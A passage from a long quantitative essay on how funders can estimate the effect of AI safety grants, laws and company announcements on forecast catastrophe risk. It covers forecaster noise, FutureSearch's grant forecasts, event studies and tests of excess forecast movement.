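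The one-point standard deviation is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. In the nuclear survey, the middle half of the experts' estimates for a crisis communications network ran from 0.02 to 4.4 points, which suggests a standard deviation above one point for a large policy. For a small grant, forecasters might all give estimates close to zero. If their answers had a standard deviation of only 0.05 points, a hundred forecasters could detect a shift of 0.01 points. But each would have to distinguish a risk of 5% from one of 4.99%, and people seldom think about risk that precisely.

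Rounding makes a small effect even harder to detect. Suppose a grant lowers every forecaster's private estimate by 0.01 points, and everyone rounds to a whole percentage. If the private estimates are spread evenly between whole numbers, one forecaster in a hundred crosses a rounding boundary and reports a cut of a full point, while the other 99 report no change. The average reported cut is accurate in a very large panel, but even if rounding were the only source of noise, the evaluator would need about 400 forecasters to detect the shift. Adding forecasters who write 5% out of habit doesn't help, because they will write 5% both times.

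Some surveys are coarser still. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 people answered the same question before and after an hour-long event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60%, so a person who went from 41% to 59% would show no change. The average stated risk rose by six points, but 61% of participants chose the same range both times. The published figures imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of at least ten points. With that much variation, detecting a shift of one basis point would take four million people.

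### Asking the same person twice

Asking one group for the risk with the grant and another group for the risk without it would be a poor design, because people disagree much more about how high the risk is than about what a grant does to it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the 2022 tournament, in which participants predicted one another's forecasts. Among superforecasters, the fifth who were most accurate at this put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the least accurate fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

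If individual estimates of the risk have a standard deviation of ten points, detecting a difference of 0.01 points between two separate groups would take eight million people in each group. The earlier calculation needed only 40,000 people because each person gave both estimates. A person's general optimism or pessimism affects both estimates and largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving disagreement about the grant itself.

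Asking the same person twice does not remove errors that the whole panel shares. Suppose every forecaster believes that AI companies will act on a grantee's research, when in fact they will ignore it. If this belief adds 0.02 points to each person's estimate, the average will also be 0.02 points too high. Adding more forecasters with the same belief would make the average look more certain without correcting it. Shared errors are a real danger, since almost everyone whose forecasts Todd scored had underestimated AI progress.

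Combining forecasts reduces individual error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that taking the median in the 2022 tournament improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individual performance. However, participants' accuracy on short-run questions was not correlated with their beliefs about existential risk, so an evaluator cannot use those scores to decide whether it is the optimists or the pessimists who share a mistake.

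### Tiny probabilities and the format of the question

How an evaluator asks for a very small probability can change the estimate more than a grant does. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate was a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, before giving their own estimate in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

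The follow-up changed the answer format and supplied the examples at the same time, so its results don't separate the two effects. The examples of lightning and a newborn becoming president (1 in 10 million) may have led people towards very small numbers, just as a percentage scale may lead them towards whole percentages. Superforecasters and experts work with probabilities more often and are probably harder to sway. Still, if a change of wording moved their median from 2% to 1.9%, that shift of ten basis points would be larger than the effect of any of the grants above.

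A grant's absolute effect depends on the starting risk, even if forecasters give the risk with and without the grant in the same format. Removing 0.5% of the risk lowers it by one basis point if it starts at 2%, but by about a 600,000th of a basis point if it starts at 1 in 30 million.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a risk as lower when it is given as a percentage than as a frequency. It recommends frequencies for probabilities below 1% and warns against comparing "1 in x" figures with different denominators. An evaluator could therefore ask in how many of a million possible worlds a catastrophe happens. "20,000 without the grant and 19,900 with it" is easier to compare than "1 in 50 and 1 in 50.25".

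### FutureSearch's forecasts for 18 proposals

An evaluator can avoid estimating tiny changes in probability by forecasting a proxy outcome, a nearer event that someone can check. Evaluators can also study proxies with methods that are impossible for extinction. For a fellowship, NunoSempere suggests comparing the later careers of applicants who barely got in with those of applicants who barely missed out.

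In August 2026 FutureSearch, which makes an AI forecasting tool, tried proxies on a larger scale. *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* covers 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking money on 31 July. For each one, the tool estimated the probability of success if a donor contributed none, part or all of the missing amount. The 54 scenarios cost $57 in total. On average the tool ran 78 searches and read 39 pages per proposal.

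FutureSearch chose uptake as the outcome because it would suit very different projects. The general question was whether, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would take a costly, publicly documented action that relied on work the project produced after 1 August 2026. Social media attention and passing citations did not count. FutureSearch then wrote a specific version for each proposal and left out projects that did not fit, such as Doom Debates, which tries to raise public awareness.

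The forecast for a donation of $0 accounts for the possibility that other funders step in. FutureSearch also asked what the donor's decision would cause, to avoid treating full funding as evidence that a project was good. The table lists the proposals in order of gain per $100,000, with forecasts for no contribution and for the full amount.

| Proposal | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Full amount | With $0 | With full amount | Gain in points | Gain per $100,000 |
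|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 | 20.0 |
| Understanding Trust | Two safety groups adopt Abram Demski's research | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 11 | 7.6 |
| Standalone world-models | A recognised safety group adopts Thane Ruthenis's research | $200,000 | 21% | 34% | 13 | 6.5 |
| Token taxes | An official document or proceeding cites its policy memo | $370,000 | 41% | 62% | 21 | 5.7 |
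| Center on Long-Term Risk | Two outside publications build on its new research | $400,000 | 38% | 55% | 17 | 4.3 |
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians back its campaign statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 31 | 3.1 |
| Apart Research | Two outside safety groups build on or cite its new research | $820,000 | 37% | 59% | 22 | 2.7 |
| AI Digest | Governments, national media or policy processes cite it three times | $682,000 | 47% | 65% | 18 | 2.6 |
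| Foresight Institute AI Nodes | Outside safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $503,000 | 16% | 29% | 13 | 2.6 |
| AI Futures Project | Two official government settings use its new materials | $456,000 | 43% | 52% | 9 | 2.0 |
| PauseAI US | Ten members of Congress sign its letter | $450,000 | 7% | 15% | 8 | 1.8 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 3 | 1.8 |
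| Evitable | Two national politicians or civil-society groups join or cite its campaigns | $1.49 million | 57% | 83% | 26 | 1.7 |
| Palisade Research | Two congressional hearings or US government publications cite its new findings | $1.13 million | 40% | 59% | 19 | 1.7 |
| GPAI Policy Lab | An outside body uses, tests or cites its proof-of-training work | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% | 16 | 0.6 |
| Transluce | Two leading AI labs or safety institutes document their use of its tools | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 10 | 0.5 |
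| Timaeus | Two outside safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Forethought | Two official policy documents cite its new research as a basis for action | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | 9 | 0.3 |

ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, has the largest gain but ranks sixth per dollar. AI Safety Camp, a part-time training programme for newcomers, rises from the lower half of the list to first place when proposals are ranked by gain per dollar. It costs $5,000 per percentage point, compared with about $32,000 for ControlAI. With $764,000, a donor could meet the funding goals of the top four proposals in this ranking and add 55 points in total, while giving $1 million to ControlAI would add 31 points.

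The ranking also depends on the size of the donation. The first $250,000 raises ControlAI's chance from 39% to 54%, or 6 points per $100,000, while the remaining $750,000 adds only about 2 points per $100,000. The first $250,000 raises GPAI Policy Lab's chance from 11% to 16%, and another $2.22 million raises it to 27%.

### What drives the forecasts

Many of the probabilities depend heavily on how strictly the outcome is defined. ControlAI advertises more than 125 British and 30 Canadian supporters, but FutureSearch counted only individually listed, sitting members of national legislatures or the European Parliament and found 120 to 130. ControlAI needs about four new names a month to reach 250 by the deadline. FutureSearch expects $250,000 to bring in 25 to 45 extra signatures, and $1 million to roughly double ControlAI's capacity outside the United States.

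Events unrelated to the donor can also affect this outcome. In September 2026, more than 70 British lawmakers asked the government to back a ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). If such interest spreads, ControlAI may reach 250 names without the grant, and an observer who saw only the final count might wrongly credit the grant.

The effect of a grant to Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI behaviour, is hard to estimate because labs don't always disclose that they use its tools. Anthropic mentioned Transluce's Docent tool in its published safety report on Claude 4, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has mentioned it in such a report for a flagship model since. FutureSearch says many organisations already use the tools privately. This private use doesn't count towards the estimate, even if it makes AI models safer, so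 the grant would partly fund efforts to press labs to disclose which tools they use.

GPAI Policy Lab wants to prove to outsiders how a company trained an AI model, without revealing the company's secrets. Nobody has shown that the necessary cryptography works at the scale of large models. Even with full funding, usable prototypes would arrive between late 2027 and mid-2028, which leaves outsiders little time to adopt them before the deadline. With a 2030 deadline, the probabilities for the same project could be quite different.

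Timaeus gains only three points for a different reason. It has merged into a large new alignment nonprofit, so one more donation would make little difference to its research. This matters to a donor, who could easily have missed it by estimating only how valuable the research is.

### How far to trust the forecasts

FutureSearch gave the same background and questions on three of the proposals to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. For Transluce's chance without a donation, FutureSearch's estimate was 21% and Claude's was 25%. For ControlAI the estimates were 39% and 55%, largely because Claude accepted the group's own supporter count. For GPAI Policy Lab they were 11% and 28%, a 17-point difference that is slightly larger than the 16-point gain FutureSearch attributes to the full $2.47 million.

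Some of that last gap came from facts that only Claude had found. The lab's chief executive sits on the scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI Act, and enforcement of the Act's rules for general-purpose AI had begun that month. Forecasters who disagree about the starting probability can still agree about a grant's effect, but these facts could change both estimates. If European regulators want proof-of-training tools soon, extra money might speed up adoption more than FutureSearch assumed, or the lab might find users without the money.

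Errors can also affect many of the proposals at once. When FutureSearch reviewed its forecasts, it slightly lowered a large share of them because governments and AI labs rarely give formal credit to outside work. If it lowered them too much, those projects look worse than they should. The error would partly cancel when a donor compares two research groups, but less so when comparing a research group with a project whose outcome does not need an official citation.

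FutureSearch sells the tool, so it has an interest in making the exercise look useful. The company says that its forecaster has outperformed leading off-the-shelf agents on thousands of other questions. None of the 18 outcomes has resolved, and the deadline is two years away.

Even after 2028, the results will provide little evidence about the gains. The forecasts imply an average of 5.9 successes if the donor gives nothing and 8.5 if the donor spends about $15.8 million to meet every funding goal. If the outcomes are independent, the number of successes without the donor's money has a standard deviation of 1.8. Seven successes would be unsurprising in either case. Evaluators could use the outcomes to check whether the probabilities were roughly calibrated, but testing the estimated effect of money would require many more proposals, with some donations assigned at random.

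### Comparing grants with one another

Sempere's GovAI estimate was a side calculation in an experiment that compared grants directly. He asked six researchers he trusted to assess nine grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018 to reduce risk from AI. Each judged how many times more valuable one grant had been than another, counting only the difference the money had made. This meant they didn't have to give a probability of catastrophe or choose one outcome for all the grants.

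The researchers first estimated the effect of each grant using two methods. In one, they made a series of pairwise comparisons. In the other, they arranged the grants in a tree and compared them with reference points, with a year of work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano near the top. They gave ranges that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. In 19 of 45 cases, a researcher's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap. Changing the method could therefore change a researcher's answer by more than they had thought plausible.

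Each researcher then saw both sets of answers, made a best guess, and about a month later discussed the grants with the others for an hour. Their final ranges mostly overlapped. On a scale where all nine grants together were worth about 100, the ranges for the Oxford grant included 0.1 to 1,000, 48 to 90, and −16 to 54. The researcher who gave the last range thought the grant might have done harm. Sempere considers the agreement a weak positive sign and says social pressure may have caused some of it. His briefing to the researchers also included some of his own opinions, which may have anchored their answers.

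Before the discussion, one researcher estimated that the Oxford grant accounted for 71% of the total value, 3.3 times as much as the next grant. Many participants also attributed most of the value to a single grant and considered several others nearly worthless. If they were right, picking the best grant matters more than estimating the average grant's value, and a funder choosing from a fixed list may need only relative values.

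Estimating relative values also takes time. Sempere put the work at 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, while FutureSearch's tool cost about $3 per proposal. But Sempere's participants had to judge everything they thought a grant had achieved, which is closer to what funders want to know than the tool's output, and harder to check. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, which asked people in the field to value funding options against one another, also found a wide range of answers. Its median respondent valued one more researcher at $125,000, and the write-up advises readers to use the results only as a very rough starting point.

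A funder can convert relative values into basis points if someone supplies an absolute value for one item. One of Sempere's participants thought a year of Christiano's work reduced existential risk by 0.03%, or three basis points. A grant worth a tenth as much would then be worth 0.3 basis points. If the true value of that year is ten times lower, every converted value is also ten times lower, but the ranking stays the same. For important decisions, Sempere recommends spelling out the steps by which a grant is supposed to help, as he did for GovAI, because other people can then challenge each number.

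### From uptake to lower risk

FutureSearch's forecasts cover only part of those steps. If a project helps only through the forecast outcome, its effect on the risk is

gain in the probability of the outcome × reduction in risk if the outcome happens.

The first factor is 0.31 for ControlAI and 0.10 for AI Safety Camp. FutureSearch does not estimate the second factor for either, and notes that the outcomes differ in importance. If getting 250 parliamentary signatures and having two research outputs adopted each lowered the risk by a tenth of a basis point, the camp would cost $5 million per basis point and ControlAI about $32 million. ControlAI would be the better purchase if the signatures lowered the risk by more than about 6.5 times as much as the adopted outputs.

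The formula also treats 250 signatures as a success and 249 as a failure, though both would influence a government almost equally. Signatures may lead to a law that reduces the risk, or to a statement that people forget. A Transluce tool may prevent an accident at a lab that never publicly mentions the tool, and an official report may cite a study whose advice turns out to be bad.

To estimate the second factor, a funder must again forecast tiny changes in the risk of catastrophe. ControlAI's $1 million grant meets Linch's price of $100 million per basis point if the 250 signatures lower the risk by about 0.03 basis points. If they lower it by 0.003 basis points, the grant costs ten times too much. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the funder would need about 55 million forecasters to tell these two possibilities apart.

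## Reading an effect from the movement of a public forecast

Comparing a public forecast before and after an event, such as a new law, can reveal an effect that nobody has tried to estimate. Forecasters do not have to judge whether the law lowers the risk by 0.01 points or by 0.02, but the evaluator has to work out what else could have moved the forecast and how much forecasters had already expected the event.

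### Horn's check on Metaculus

Ulrik Horn tried this in a post on an effective altruism forum, apparently in November 2023. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and Britain had hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park a few days later. More than a week after the governments' announcements, Horn looked at four Metaculus questions about AI risk and saw no significant fall in the forecast risk, which seemed, if anything, to have risen. He suspected that his enthusiasm had followed the amount of media coverage more than any change in the danger.

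He had only looked at the last stretch of each graph, where he couldn't make out daily changes, and he told anyone making a big decision to do more rigorous work. More ambitiously, he suggested that when someone announces a new organisation, or an organisation reaches a surprising milestone, the movement of the forecasts might show how much that organisation has reduced the risk.

One critic replied that Horn should keep his optimism and trust Metaculus less. The critic's main evidence was the site's forecast for the first "weakly general" AI system, which then stood at February 2026 and was getting earlier. Two of the question's four criteria set limits on training data that language models could not meet, so the forecasters seemed to have ignored the rules. The critic was right about that question. Metaculus later showed a median of 23 June 2028 from about 1,700 forecasters, even though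 AI had meanwhile progressed faster than most forecasts. But anyone who trusts forecasts only when they fall after good news will learn nothing from them.

The same reply suggested several ways the forecasters might have been reasonable. They might have expected governments to act and lowered their forecasts months earlier, or they might have needed more time. The wording of a question might have kept them from expressing greater optimism. Or pessimistic newcomers might have joined after the announcements and hidden a fall in the existing forecasters' estimates.

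Newcomers can easily raise the average forecast even when every existing forecaster lowers theirs. Suppose 100 forecasters give an average of 10%, and good news leads each of them to lower their forecast by 0.2 points. If ten new people arrive with forecasts of 20%, the average rises to 10.7%. An evaluator who has the individual forecasts can correct for this by counting only people who made a forecast both before and after the news. Slow forecasters are harder to deal with. If only ten of the original 100 revisit the question within a week, the average falls by 0.02 points instead of 0.2, and the evaluator can't tell whether the other 90 disagree with the news or haven't looked.

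### The question, the window and the baseline

A more careful version of Horn's check starts with a question whose probability should fall when AI gets safer. Some questions look suitable but also depend on other dangers. One in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) asks whether AI will be the cause if a global catastrophe occurs. At one point 384 forecasters put this at 30%, with a range from 10% to 66.6%. If AI has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe and everything else together has a 7% chance, AI's share is 30%. A treaty that cut the other dangers to 5% would raise AI's share to 37.5% without making AI more dangerous.

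The next choice is the window, the time between the two readings. A one-day window excludes most other news but also most of the forecasters' response. A three-month window gives everyone time to respond, but the forecast may also move because of new models, accidents and changes in government plans.

The evaluator also needs a baseline for how the forecast would have moved without the event. The simplest baseline, no change, is a little off even in a quiet year, because a forecast with a fixed deadline should fall as time passes safely. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its weekly dashboard, AIRO, the AI models on it gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe within twelve months and 6% by 2050. A safe year should therefore lower the 2050 forecast by about one basis point. A drift of that size hardly matters when evaluating a treaty, but it is as large as the effect of an unusually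 good grant.

A better baseline is how much the forecast typically moves in a week without major news. If that is 0.3 points, a movement of 0.4 points in the week of an event is weak evidence that the event had any effect.

### Why only a surprise moves the forecast

Suppose forecasters think that a law will pass with probability q. They put the risk at p1 if it passes and p0 if it fails. Before the vote, a consistent forecast has to average the two:

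forecast before = q × p1 + (1 − q) × p0

If the law passes, the forecast becomes p1. Subtracting the first number from the second gives

movement = (1 − q) × (p1 − p0).

The factor 1 − q measures how surprising the law's passage is. With q = 80%, p0 = 10% and p1 = 8%, the forecast before the vote is 8.4%. When the law passes, the forecast falls only 0.4 points, to 8%, although the law lowers the probability by 2 points. The table shows the same law with different chances of passing.

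| Chance of passing | Forecast before the vote | Movement if it passes | Movement if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.6% | −1.6 points | +0.4 points |
| 50% | 9.0% | −1.0 points | +1.0 points |
| 80% | 8.4% | −0.4 points | +1.6 points |
| 95% | 8.1% | −0.1 points | +1.9 points |

The rest of the effect entered the forecast before the vote. If campaigners raised the law's chance from 20% to 80% over the previous year, the forecast fell from 9.6% to 8.4% during that year, in small steps that no observer would connect with a vote. An evaluator who looks only at the day of the vote will also rank laws badly. A minor law worth 0.6 points that passes after being given a 10% chance moves the forecast by 0.54 points that day, more than the law worth 2 points that everyone expected.

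To correct for this, the evaluator divides the movement by 1 − q. In the main example, 0.4 divided by 0.2 gives the full 2 points. The correction requires an accurate q, especially when passage is likely. If the true chance was 90%, the forecast moves by only 0.2 points, and an evaluator who believes it was 80% will calculate an effect of 1 point instead of 2. Dividing by a small number also enlarges every other error. At q = 95%, a random movement of 0.1 points in the forecast shifts the estimated effect by 2 points in either direction.

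The same arithmetic is a problem for Horn's idea about new organisations. A new research group might launch unexpectedly, with forecasters giving it a 30% chance of success, and success would lower the risk by 0.1 points. The launch then lowers the forecast by 0.03 points, and success would lower it by another 0.07. If the group fails, the forecast rises by 0.03 points when this becomes known, and the group appears to have done harm. An established group that does exactly as well as everyone expected never moves the forecast.

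### When the event is also news about the danger

Dividing by 1 − q works only if forecasters learn nothing about the world from the law's passage except that the law has passed. The earlier example of an alarming world and a calm one does not meet this condition. In that example, the law passes with probability 31%, and the forecast rises from 7.5% to 12.3% when it does, even though the law makes both worlds safer.

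The forecast rises by about 4.8 points. Dividing by 0.69 gives 6.9 points, which is exactly the misleading difference between the two conditional forecasts. The correction only undoes the discount for surprise, so a before-and-after reading has the same bias as subtracting one conditional forecast from the other.

This may also be why Horn saw no fall. Two governments that suddenly take AI seriously may have seen evidence that worries them. If their actions lowered the risk by half a point but also persuaded forecasters that it had been half a point higher all along, the graph would have stayed flat.

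An event can also change the odds of other policies. Suppose a voluntary agreement lowers the chance of a binding law from 26% to 16%, and the law would have cut the risk by 2 percentage points. The agreement then adds 0.2 points of risk, which offsets some or all of its direct benefit. The forecast should include this change, because the lower chance of a law is a consequence of the agreement. But an evaluator who uses the forecast's movement to judge whether the agreement's own terms work will get the wrong answer.

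### Event studies in finance and politics

Economists face similar problems when they estimate how a merger or a court ruling affects a company's value. In an event study, they measure how the share price moves when the news comes out and subtract the movement they would have expected anyway. If a share normally moves by the same percentage as the market, and it gains 5% on a day when the market gains 1%, they attribute the other 4% to the news.

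The economists Erik Snowberg, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz combined this method with prediction markets. On the day of the 2004 US presidential election, early exit polls wrongly suggested that John Kerry was ahead of George W. Bush. The price of a contract on a Bush victory fell, then climbed as officials counted the votes, and share prices fell and rose with it. The day was useful because the mistaken polls changed people's beliefs about who would win without giving them any new information about the economy.

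An evaluator can treat such a day as a generalised version of the surprise formula:

change in forecast = change in q × (p1 − p0).

For instance, if Bush's chance drops by 25 points and shares lose 0.5%, investors think a Bush victory is worth 2% of share prices. For AI, a market on a bill could give q, the bill's chance of passing, and a separate forecast could give the risk of catastrophe. If the bill's chance rises from 30% to 55% and the catastrophe forecast falls by half a point, the implied effect of passing the bill is a 2-point reduction in risk. The evaluator can use every large movement in the bill's price without waiting for the final vote.

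But most things that change a bill's chances are also evidence about AI. A frightening accident both makes regulation more likely and raises the forecast risk. One AI equivalent of a mistaken exit poll would be a bill that fails by one vote because a supporter misses a flight, which isn't evidence about AI. Such events are rare, and an evaluator can't arrange them.

Even when a suitable accident occurs, an event study needs a price that many people trade, a surprise at a known time and no other important news in the window. Forecasts about AI often have too few traders. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*, a play-money market with a deadline at the end of 2026, stood at 25% with three traders, so one person could have moved the price by several points. Evaluators depend on polls of people or AI models for forecasts of the catastrophe itself, and respondents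 lose nothing by leaving an old forecast unchanged.

### How much movement is too much

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin derived a way to check whether a forecast moves more than the evidence can justify. Write p for today's forecast and p′ for tomorrow's. If forecasters use their information well, they can't predict the direction of their own next change, so p′ equals p on average. It follows that the expected squared movement is

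average of (p′ − p)² = average of p′² − p².

Uncertainty can be measured as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Its expected fall from today to tomorrow is

(p − p²) − average of (p′ − p′²) = average of p′² − p²,

because p and the average of p′ cancel. The two results are the same. In a rational forecast, squared movement must on average be matched by a fall in uncertainty.

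For example, the law has an 80% chance of passing, which would move the forecast from 8.4% to 8%, and a 20% chance of failing, which would move it to 10%. The expected squared movement is 0.8 × 0.004² + 0.2 × 0.016² = 0.000064. Uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.076944 before the vote to an average of 0.07688 after it.

The squared daily movements of a forecast, added up until the question resolves, have an expected total of p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability, because no uncertainty remains once the answer is known. For a forecast starting at 10%, that total is 0.09. A two-point movement contributes 0.02² = 0.0004, so about 225 such movements would reach the expected total, leaving nothing for the final step to 0% or 100%. For AIRO's forecast of 6% by 2050, the expected total is 0.0564. If that forecast moved by one point every week, it would reach the total in less than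 11 years, with more than 13 years left before 2050.

Evaluators can also apply the test to a shorter period. Suppose a forecast moves by one percentage point every week for a year and ends where it began. Its movement totals 0.0052, but its uncertainty hasn't fallen. Most likely, forecasters overreact to news and then correct themselves, or the panel gives slightly different answers each time. In either case, a one-point drop in the week of a treaty is weak evidence of the treaty's effect, because the forecast will probably recover within a few weeks.

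A single forecast can exceed the limit by chance, because the limit applies to average movement. Its total squared movement has at most a one-in-ten chance of reaching ten times the expected amount, so only an extreme excess is convincing on its own. The test works better on many questions at once, though forecasts about AI risk tend to move together and so provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. The test also can't show whether a forecast is at the right level before the question resolves. A panel that forecast 10% every week would show no excess movement whether the true risk was 1% or 50%.

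### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) looks like a good instrument for measuring the Accord's effect. Its AI models search the web themselves every week and give a short rationale and their key sources with each probability, so an evaluator could check whether the Accord played any part. The human experts on the institute's LEAP panel answer in occasional waves, so an evaluator using their forecasts would need a window of months.

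AIRO's launch figures are from 10 September, 19 days before the Accord was signed. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes how warnings from AI researchers on 8 September prompted a wave of public questions about extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Some models' first forecasts may already have reflected these warnings, while other models' forecasts may not have reflected them until a week later. Comparing 10 September with early October would therefore mix the effect of the Accord with that of the warnings. A better comparison is between the last weekly forecast before 29 September and the first one after it.

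A surprisingly strong AI system released in the same week as the Accord could still push the forecast up while the Accord pushed it down. When the forecast launched, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the forecasting models what they would predict if the best AI systems in March 2027 were more capable than expected, at the 75th percentile of the models' own predictions. Their probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

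The panel's membership also changes. AIRO takes the median forecast of the four top-scoring models on an index of AI capabilities, with no more than one from each model family, and new releases replace old ones. At launch, the forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5%, from Anthropic's Opus 5, to 7.5%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Suppose the other two were 5.5% and 6.5%, which would give the published median of 6%. If a new model with a forecast of 7% replaced Opus 5, the median would rise to 6.75% without any news about the world. An evaluator should compare the same models before and after, just as they should compare the same people when newcomers join a human panel.

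With an AI forecaster, unlike a human one, an evaluator could run the same model several times on a single day with the news of the Accord and several times with that news removed from its search results. Other events and changes of panel then wouldn't affect the comparison. The result would still depend on how far the forecasts made without the news already allowed for some agreement.

To correct for those expectations, an evaluator needs the Accord's q, which the nearest market doesn't provide. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* showed a 26% chance that the federal government would impose at least one new AI safety requirement on a private developer or deployer in 2026. The Accord is voluntary, so signing it wouldn't resolve that question as yes. Traders could have thought the Accord almost certain and a binding requirement unlikely, or the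 reverse.

### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic's announcement at least had a precise date, 30 November, but Dario Amodei had already prepared the public for it. In mid-September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve AI, and that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. The essay gave forecasters a reason to expect a pause, which should lower the risk, and a reason to think the danger was closer than they had believed.

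Traders were betting on a pause well before it came. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reproduces a 10 October post from the prediction market Polymarket. If Anthropic had announced a pause that afternoon, a catastrophe forecast that already reflected those odds would have moved by only 60% of the pause's full effect, so a pause worth half a percentage point would have moved it by 0.3 points.

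The probability depends on what counts as a pause. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed a 13% chance that xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI would pause any AI training or development for safety reasons before 2027. Anthropic is one of those four companies and October comes before 2027, so the two probabilities can't describe the same kind of pause at the same moment. A stricter question, Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, stood at 12%. It required a company to stop all runs above a certain size before 2026, for any length of time. Anthropic postponed the main training of one model and continued its other research. That could count as a pause under Solflare's rules but not under the stricter ones.

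The evaluator would divide a movement by 0.87 if q were 13% and by 0.6 if q were 40%, so a fall of 0.3 points would become an effect of 0.34 or 0.5 points. The evaluator can't learn from either price what forecasters expected on the morning of 30 November. Solflare also bars anyone with material non-public information from trading, so Anthropic employees who knew about the plan couldn't legally correct the price. This helps to keep the announcement a surprise but makes the market a worse guide to what was about to happen.

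Anthropic's shares meet the conditions of an event study better than any forecast of catastrophe. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on the news. That implies an earlier price of about $91.50, but the shares had dipped below $83 the previous week. They had therefore already gained more than 10% within days, and a rise of 8% was not unusual for them. The price also measures what the company is worth to investors, who may have liked the savings on computing power, or the prospect of a law that slows Anthropic's rivals, without considering the risk of catastrophe.

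Lifland's estimate avoids the problems of surprise and other news because modellers can run their model of AI progress with and without the delay while keeping everything else the same. It also separates the effects of the different parts of Amodei's announcement, whereas any public forecast would have shown only their combined effect. Anthropic's other measure, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research, has a much larger effect than the training delay, which is credited with two or three days. If the wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

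Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because each generation of AI helps to build the next, so the lost time adds up. Researchers can keep working with the previous generation, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the delay. These results fit well with Lifland's, but they don't confirm the model, since any mistake in it would affect both sets of results.

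Suppose that a year's delay would halve AIRO's 6% risk, and that shorter delays would reduce it proportionally. A training delay of two and a half days would then lower the risk by about 0.02 percentage points, and the 37-day delay from the waiting period would lower it by about 0.30. If the whole announcement came as a surprise, the forecast should fall by 0.32 points. If forecasters had already given it a 40% chance, the forecast should fall by 0.19. Replacing a single model on AIRO's panel could move the median by more than that.

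The conversion also depends on how dangerous the funder thinks AI is. *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for rules to slow AI development in the United States, gives an illustrative example in which the chance of an AI takeover is 75% if development proceeds at full speed and about 40% under strict limits on risk. If a year's delay lowered the risk as much as those limits, two and a half days would lower it by 24 basis points, about twelve times as much as on AIRO's numbers.

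## When forecasts and actual risk move differently

An evaluator can isolate how much one event moved a forecast by correcting for surprise, other news and changes in the panel. Even then, the forecast may have moved because the event changed the danger, because it changed what forecasters know about the danger, or both. For example, a new lock makes a burglary less likely, while a report on burglaries in the neighbourhood only tells a homeowner how likely one already was, although it may lead them to buy a lock.

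### Changes in danger and changes in knowledge

To separate the two, the evaluator needs an idea of actual risk that differs from the forecast. One way to define it is as the probability that someone would give who knew all the relevant facts that exist today, such as whether a particular AI system has a dangerous flaw. Outside forecasters don't know this. If they think the system has a 20% chance of having the flaw, and that the risk of catastrophe is 30% with the flaw and 5% without it, their forecast is

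0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

The actual risk is either 30% or 5%. The table shows four things that could happen next, all assuming the system has the flaw. The safeguard in the first row removes two percentage points of risk whether or not the system has the flaw.

| Event | Actual risk | Forecast | Credit from the forecast shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company adds a safeguard that works, and forecasters notice | 30% to 28% | 10% to 8% | 2 points |
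| Testers find the flaw and the company fixes most of it | 30% to 12% | 10% to 12% | −2 points |
| An engineer makes the same fix and nobody outside hears of it | 30% to 12% | 10% to 10% | 0 |
| Testers miss the flaw and the company announces a clean result | 30% to 30% | 10% to 5% | 5 points |

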